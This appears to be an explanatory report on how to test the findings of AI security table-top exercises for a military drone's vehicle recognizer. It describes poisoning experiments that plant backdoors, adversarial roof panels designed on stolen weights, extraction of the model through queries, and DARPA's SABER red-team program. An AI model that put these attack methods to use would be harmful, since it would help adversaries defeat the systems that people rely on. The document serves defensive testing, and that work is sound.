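They should also avoid testing for a weakness they could simply fix. For example, encrypting a file may cost less than proving that a laboratory can read it from the wreckage. They should pay for tests whose results could change what the program does.

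### What a test can settle

The Department of War calls testing "the most effective way to prove or disprove any uncertainty" in a table top's findings. For a machine learning model, testing is much better at proving that an attack can work than at ruling it out. One printed panel that hides a truck is enough to prove it, but if ten panels fail, a different panel might still work, or the same ones might under other conditions.

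The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025), written for government test teams, explains why comprehensive testing is no longer feasible for many AI components. Their outputs are hard to predict, can change with small differences in the input, and depend on the training data in complicated ways. Frequent changes to the system make testing harder still. It concludes that evaluators are less able to generalize from particular tests, and recommends that programs involve testers from the start of development and test the datasets and the whole system as well as the model.

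Testers therefore need to decide in advance which result would change a score. For an attack with many variants, the Department of War suggests considering the worst case. For the roof panel, the worst case is the attacker who has the real weights. If that attacker fails repeatedly, the program can probably skip testing the weaker attacker, but if that attacker succeeds, the weaker one still needs a separate test.

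### Retraining on tainted data

The poisoning row depends on the assumption that the attacker adds enough bad labels to create a backdoor. To check this, the contractor can copy the training set to isolated computers and mislabel some marked trucks as cars. It could try 10, 25, 50, 100 and 200 bad labels, training three models for each amount and three more on clean data. That makes 18 training runs, which is practical for a small recognizer.

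Testers would then show every model three sets of pictures that it has never seen:

- ordinary vehicles, to see whether overall accuracy gives the attack away
- trucks with the mark, to measure how many the model labels as cars
- the same trucks without the mark, to make sure that the mark causes the error

The clean models should be tested on the marked trucks too. If they also make mistakes, the mark is partly working as camouflage, and the poison explains less of the effect. Three runs at each amount of poison can't distinguish a 60 percent chance of success from a 90 percent one, but they should show roughly where the backdoor begins to appear.

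The labeling firm needs its own test. Someone mixes the bad labels into a normal batch, and the usual checkers review it without being told about them. If they notice a pattern, the attack may fail even though the training runs showed that it could succeed.

A different test looks for a backdoor in the weights already on the drones. Testers take $n$ pictures of trucks and have a computer search for a small pattern that turns them all into cars:

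$$\min_{m,\,p}\ \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} L\big(f_\theta((1-m)\odot x_i + m\odot p),\ \text{car}\big) + \lambda\,\|m\|_1$$

Here $p$ is the pattern, and the mask $m$ has a value between 0 and 1 for each pixel that sets how much of the pattern covers the picture $x_i$. $\odot$ means pixel-by-pixel multiplication. The last term penalizes large masks, with weight $\lambda$. Any model has some pattern that misleads it, but an unusually small one is a reason to suspect that somebody planted it.

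The deliberately poisoned models show how far to trust this search. A clean result on the real weights is useful evidence if the search finds the planted mark in 14 of the 15 poisoned models, but very weak evidence if it finds the mark in only three. Even a good search may miss other kinds of trigger.

The search also shouldn't change the likelihood score, because it looks for an attack that has already happened. If it finds a likely backdoor, the program has an incident to deal with.

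### From edited pictures to a truck on a range

A test of the roof panel can begin on a computer. Testers paste panels onto stored frames from the unit's flights and compare the recognizer's results with no panel, a random pattern of the same size, and a pattern designed to mislead it. They should design one set of misleading patterns using a substitute model and another using the real weights. The difference between the two success rates shows how much an attacker gains by stealing the weights, a question left open in the extraction row.

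Testers print the patterns that do well on the computer and put them on a truck at a test range. In the field trial, they should count visits instead of single frames, because the crew needs only one good look to add the truck to its list. In the example, a visit lasts 40 minutes and includes four looks.

Suppose the truck stays off the list in 8 of 20 visits. The measured rate is 40 percent, but so small a trial is consistent with anything from about 20 to 60 percent. Showing that an attack rarely works takes longer. If the true chance were 5 percent, the drone would still catch the truck on 59 visits in a row with probability

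$$0.95^{59} \approx 0.048$$

Testers need about 60 visits without a failure before they can say, with 95 percent confidence, that the panel works less than 5 percent of the time. That takes 40 hours over the range, or about seven six-hour flights. Parking four trucks side by side would not cut this to ten hours, because all four would be in the same light.

Before booking the range, the program should remember that scoring the roof panel's likelihood as 5 instead of 4 would not change its risk level. The two scoring panels disagreed mainly about the roof panel's impact.

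A much cheaper trial can address that disagreement. Testers replay recorded video to a crew, remove a truck from the nomination list, and time how long the crew takes to report it. They need no printed panel, aircraft or machine-learning specialist. The crew must not know which recordings were altered, and should not have taken part in the table top. The result also applies to poisoning, since the crew's screen looks the same in both attacks. The group that gave the roof-panel attack a 3 gave poisoning a 5, and the trial may show that the two deserve the same score.

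### Copying on a budget

To test extraction through queries, the program gives a team an ordinary account on a separate copy of the contractor's test service. At the example's limit of 200 images a day, the team can submit 18,000 images in one retraining cycle. The test plan should also limit the number of vehicles, since one image can show many.

The team trains a copy after 1,000, 5,000 and 18,000 images and measures how often each copy agrees with the recognizer on frames from the unit's flights. Agreement alone doesn't measure how much a copy helps an attacker, so the team should also design roof panels on each copy and try them on the real model. In the earlier invented figures, having the real weights raised the success rate from 40 to 90 percent. If panels from the best copy reach only 55 percent, querying the model helps an attacker far less than stealing the weights, and the program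 should protect the files first. The contractor's staff should not know about the test, so the team can record whether anyone notices the queries.

The scored row concerns the crashed drone, which the program can't test with queries. So it gives an anti-tamper laboratory a spare onboard computer loaded with dummy weights and measures how many days the laboratory takes to extract a working model.

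| Test | What it needs | Result that would lower a score | Result that would raise a score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tainted retraining | Training data and code, the pretrained model, isolated computers, the labeling firm's cooperation | A backdoor needs more bad labels than one account could change, or the checkers catch them (likelihood) | A few dozen labels work in every run, and the checkers miss them (likelihood) |
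| Crew trial | Recorded video, the crew's display, several crews | Crews find the missing truck quickly (impact) | The truck leaves before they notice (impact) |
| Roof panel | The weights, a substitute model, stored frames, then a truck, a drone and range time | The truck stays off the list in few visits (likelihood) | It stays off in most visits, in sun and shade (likelihood) |
| Copying by queries | A separate test service and a fixed budget | Panels from the copy work no better than panels from the substitute (impact) | They work nearly as well as panels from the real weights (impact) |
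| Captured hardware | A spare onboard computer and a laboratory | Recovery takes longer than the weights stay in use (likelihood) | Recovery takes days (likelihood) |

These tests create new risks. The contractor must keep the poisoned models away from its signing key, and sharing the weights with another team gives thieves one more place to steal them. A panel that works is also worth protecting, because a photograph of it on an open range could help an enemy.

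### DARPA's attempt to build a red team for AI

The program also needs people and places for these tests. In March 2025, Bastian (2025) told prospective contractors in *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)* that the department had no testing ground where AI red teams, which imitate an enemy to find weaknesses, could combine physical, digital and cyber attacks. The department also lacked proper guidelines for certifying such teams, he said. Bastian, an Army lieutenant colonel, manages SABER for DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency. He was making the case for SABER, so his account may be somewhat pessimistic.

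He describes a gap between the laboratory and the field. DARPA's announcement, *Sharpening AI warfighting advantage on the battlefield* (2025), notes that most demonstrations have given researchers complete control of the data and access to the model's inner workings. DARPA's program page, *SABER*, calls the operational security risks of AI on the battlefield "largely unknown". The agency wants a model red team that can attack ground vehicles and drones in realistic conditions, focusing on systems the military could deploy within one to three years.

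SABER's definition of its scope would help a table top. Bastian includes any attack whose effect falls on the AI, whether the attacker uses a cyber intrusion, electronic warfare or a method aimed at the model, and excludes ordinary cyber effects. That rule puts the painted truck in scope, so participants don't need to argue about whether paint counts as a cyberattack. DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025) confirms that tampering with the software environment in which a model runs also counts. The program covers "discriminative" AI, which classifies or recognizes things, and leaves out language models. It would therefore cover the example recognizer but not a model that summarizes intelligence reports.

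The plan lasts 24 months and includes two nine-month series of exercises. In the first, the red team tries to slow down a self-driving ground vehicle. In the second, it tries to make a small drone fail on reconnaissance or strike missions. Each series has experiments at the end of months 1, 3, 6 and 9, and Bastian scores the red team's effectiveness as

$$R = \frac{1}{\theta_P P + \theta_T T + \theta_C C}$$

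where $P$ is the system's performance under attack divided by its normal performance, and $T$ and $C$ are the time and cost of producing the attack on a normalized scale. The weights $\theta$ add up to 1. Suppose they are equal, the attack cuts the vehicle's speed to 60 percent of normal, and $T$ and $C$ are 0.5 and 0.4. Then $R$ is 2. Cutting the speed to 30 percent would raise it to 2.5, a gain of 25 percent. Bastian's targets for the last three experiments are gains of 10, 20 and 40 percent over the first.

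The formula has the same weakness as other combined scores. Cutting $T$ from 0.5 to 0.2 would also raise $R$ to 2.5, though the vehicle's speed would not change. In the drone series, the slides give the mission failure rate as the measure under attack. Taken literally, this would make $P$ rise and $R$ fall as the attack improved. The formula makes sense if $P$ uses the success rate under attack instead.

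A table top exercise could still use measurements from hands-on tests. If testers log the hours and money they spend on the roof panel, the next opposing force lead can start from those figures when estimating the time and money an attack would take.

SABER's experimental results may not be available for some time. Kitware, a software company, announced a $4 million award to develop physical attacks. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *BAE Systems to help defend military artificial intelligence (AI) from data poisoning* reports a $3.9 million award to BAE Systems. Lockheed Martin received about $4.7 million in February 2026, according to BidPulsar's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)*, a copy of a government contract notice. DARPA's program page describes SABER's aims but gives no experimental results, so a weapon program that holds a table top exercise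 this year should plan its own tests.

### The calendar

The Department of War bases its schedule on past exercises. Preparation takes 30 to 60 days, the exercise 3 to 5, and analysis 30 to 60, so 63 to 125 days pass before reporting starts. The recognizer gets new weights every 90 days. If preparation begins on a random day of that cycle, the shortest schedule has a 70 percent chance of including an update. The longest always includes one and has a 39 percent chance of including two.

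The actual schedule may be longer. The data analyst can need three weeks to organize the notes. Three meetings of three days each follow, with two to three weeks between them, so the analysis can take 58 to 72 days. The department also recommends holding the kickoff two to four weeks before the main exercise, and the 3 to 5 days don't include that gap. The MBCRA Automation Tool can save some time by synchronizing notes, calculating risk scores and drafting the briefing. The Army and Air Force developed it, and it is free to department users. Its sponsors are paying for upgrades that would also generate test plans.

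An update makes only the parts of the table that were measured on the old model out of date, such as the success rate of a panel. It doesn't change the subcontractor's logins, the unencrypted file or the crew's habits. The contractor should save the panels and marked trucks from its tests and run them against every new set of weights. It should also design new panels, since an attacker who learned of the update would do the same.

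Some tests can also start before the final briefing. The digital test of the roof panel needs only stored frames, a substitute and the weights, so there is no benefit in waiting two months for a score before starting it. The department encourages analysts to look for tests that are easy to run in a laboratory.

### How many attacks fit, and when to hold a smaller exercise

A team that discusses attacks for six hours a day, at 20 minutes each, gets through 18 a day, or 54 in three days. Few three-day exercises have that much time. In the department's sample agenda for an exercise with the kickoff in the same week, briefings and team sessions take up the first day and the start of the second, and the third day ends with lessons learned and planning. If four hours remain for attacks on each of the last two days, the team can discuss 24 attacks.

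The recognizer could take up much of the eight hours. The poisoning, evasion and extraction rows and the variants already mentioned add up to nine cases, which take three hours at 20 minutes each. At 30 minutes each, which is more realistic if the crew first reacts to a normal screen, they take four and a half hours. A control team that also wants to cover the radio, the ground station and the landing system needs either a longer exercise or a separate session for the model.

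The department's one-day "mini" table top is a natural choice for that session. The guide recommends it for small stand-alone systems and for judging quickly what a newly found vulnerability means for the mission. It also lists general reasons to repeat a table top, including upgrades, new environments and changes in what attackers can do. For the recognizer, those reasons could become rules like these, which are proposals:

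| Change | Response |
|---|---|
| Scheduled retraining from the same sources | Repeat the saved tests. Hold no exercise unless a result would change a score. |
| New labeling firm, image source or pretrained model | Hold a mini exercise on poisoning, with the new supplier in the room. |
| New camera, flying height or region | Run the digital evasion test on new footage, then hold a mini exercise on the results. |
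| A drone or laptop goes missing | Hold a mini exercise within days on the theft and the attacks it enables. |
| The recognizer's output triggers an action without the crew's check | Hold a full exercise, because every impact score may change. |

A mini exercise should start from the analysis table from the earlier exercise. The department wants repeated table tops to build on one another, and participants who only have to revise nine rows can finish in a day.

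### Do the rankings predict what testers find?

All this planning assumes that the attacks at the top of the matrix are most worth testing. People who use table tops praise them, but without named cases or figures their praise can't establish that. The process doesn't produce the evidence by itself either. Under the Department of War's criteria, a table top is complete once the control team has delivered the notes and the table and given both briefings. The tests come later, and may involve different people who have no reason to go back and check the scores against the results.

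A program that compared its scores with its test results could still overrate its ranking if it tested only the attacks with the highest scores. Suppose a table top produces 40 attacks, testers try the ten with the highest scores, and seven work. If 21 of the other 30 would also have worked, ten attacks chosen at random would have done just as well on average.

A convincing study would have to test some of the attacks that the panel dismissed. It might take ten systems and, for each, test the ten highest-ranked attacks and ten drawn at random from the rest. The analysts would lock their scores beforehand, and the testers would not see them. Every attack would get the same limit on time and money. For likelihood, the researchers could then calculate

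$$C = P(s_{\text{worked}} > s_{\text{failed}}) + \tfrac{1}{2}P(s_{\text{worked}} = s_{\text{failed}})$$

Here $s_{\text{worked}}$ is the likelihood score of a randomly chosen attack that worked, and $s_{\text{failed}}$ is the score of one that failed. A perfect ranking gives 1, and a random ranking gives about 0.5. The calculation would have to account for the study testing a larger share of the high-ranked attacks than of the others. Impact needs a separate comparison between the mission effect the panel predicted and the one operators experienced in the test.

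The study should also compare the table top's ranking with that of one experienced attacker, who could rank the same list alone in an afternoon. If the attacker's ranking did just as well, the department would have to justify the table top by what it teaches the participants. Having a second panel score the same attacks would show how much the scores depend on who is on the panel. The study should report results for attacks on models separately, because skill at predicting break-ins may not carry over to predicting what fools a camera-based model.

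Two hundred tests would be expensive, and programs may be unwilling to publish failures, though they could release only the scores and outcomes without identifying the system. Starting with SABER would be cheaper. A table top panel could read and score the red team's plans before each experiment, and DARPA could then compare the panel's predictions with what happened to the vehicle.
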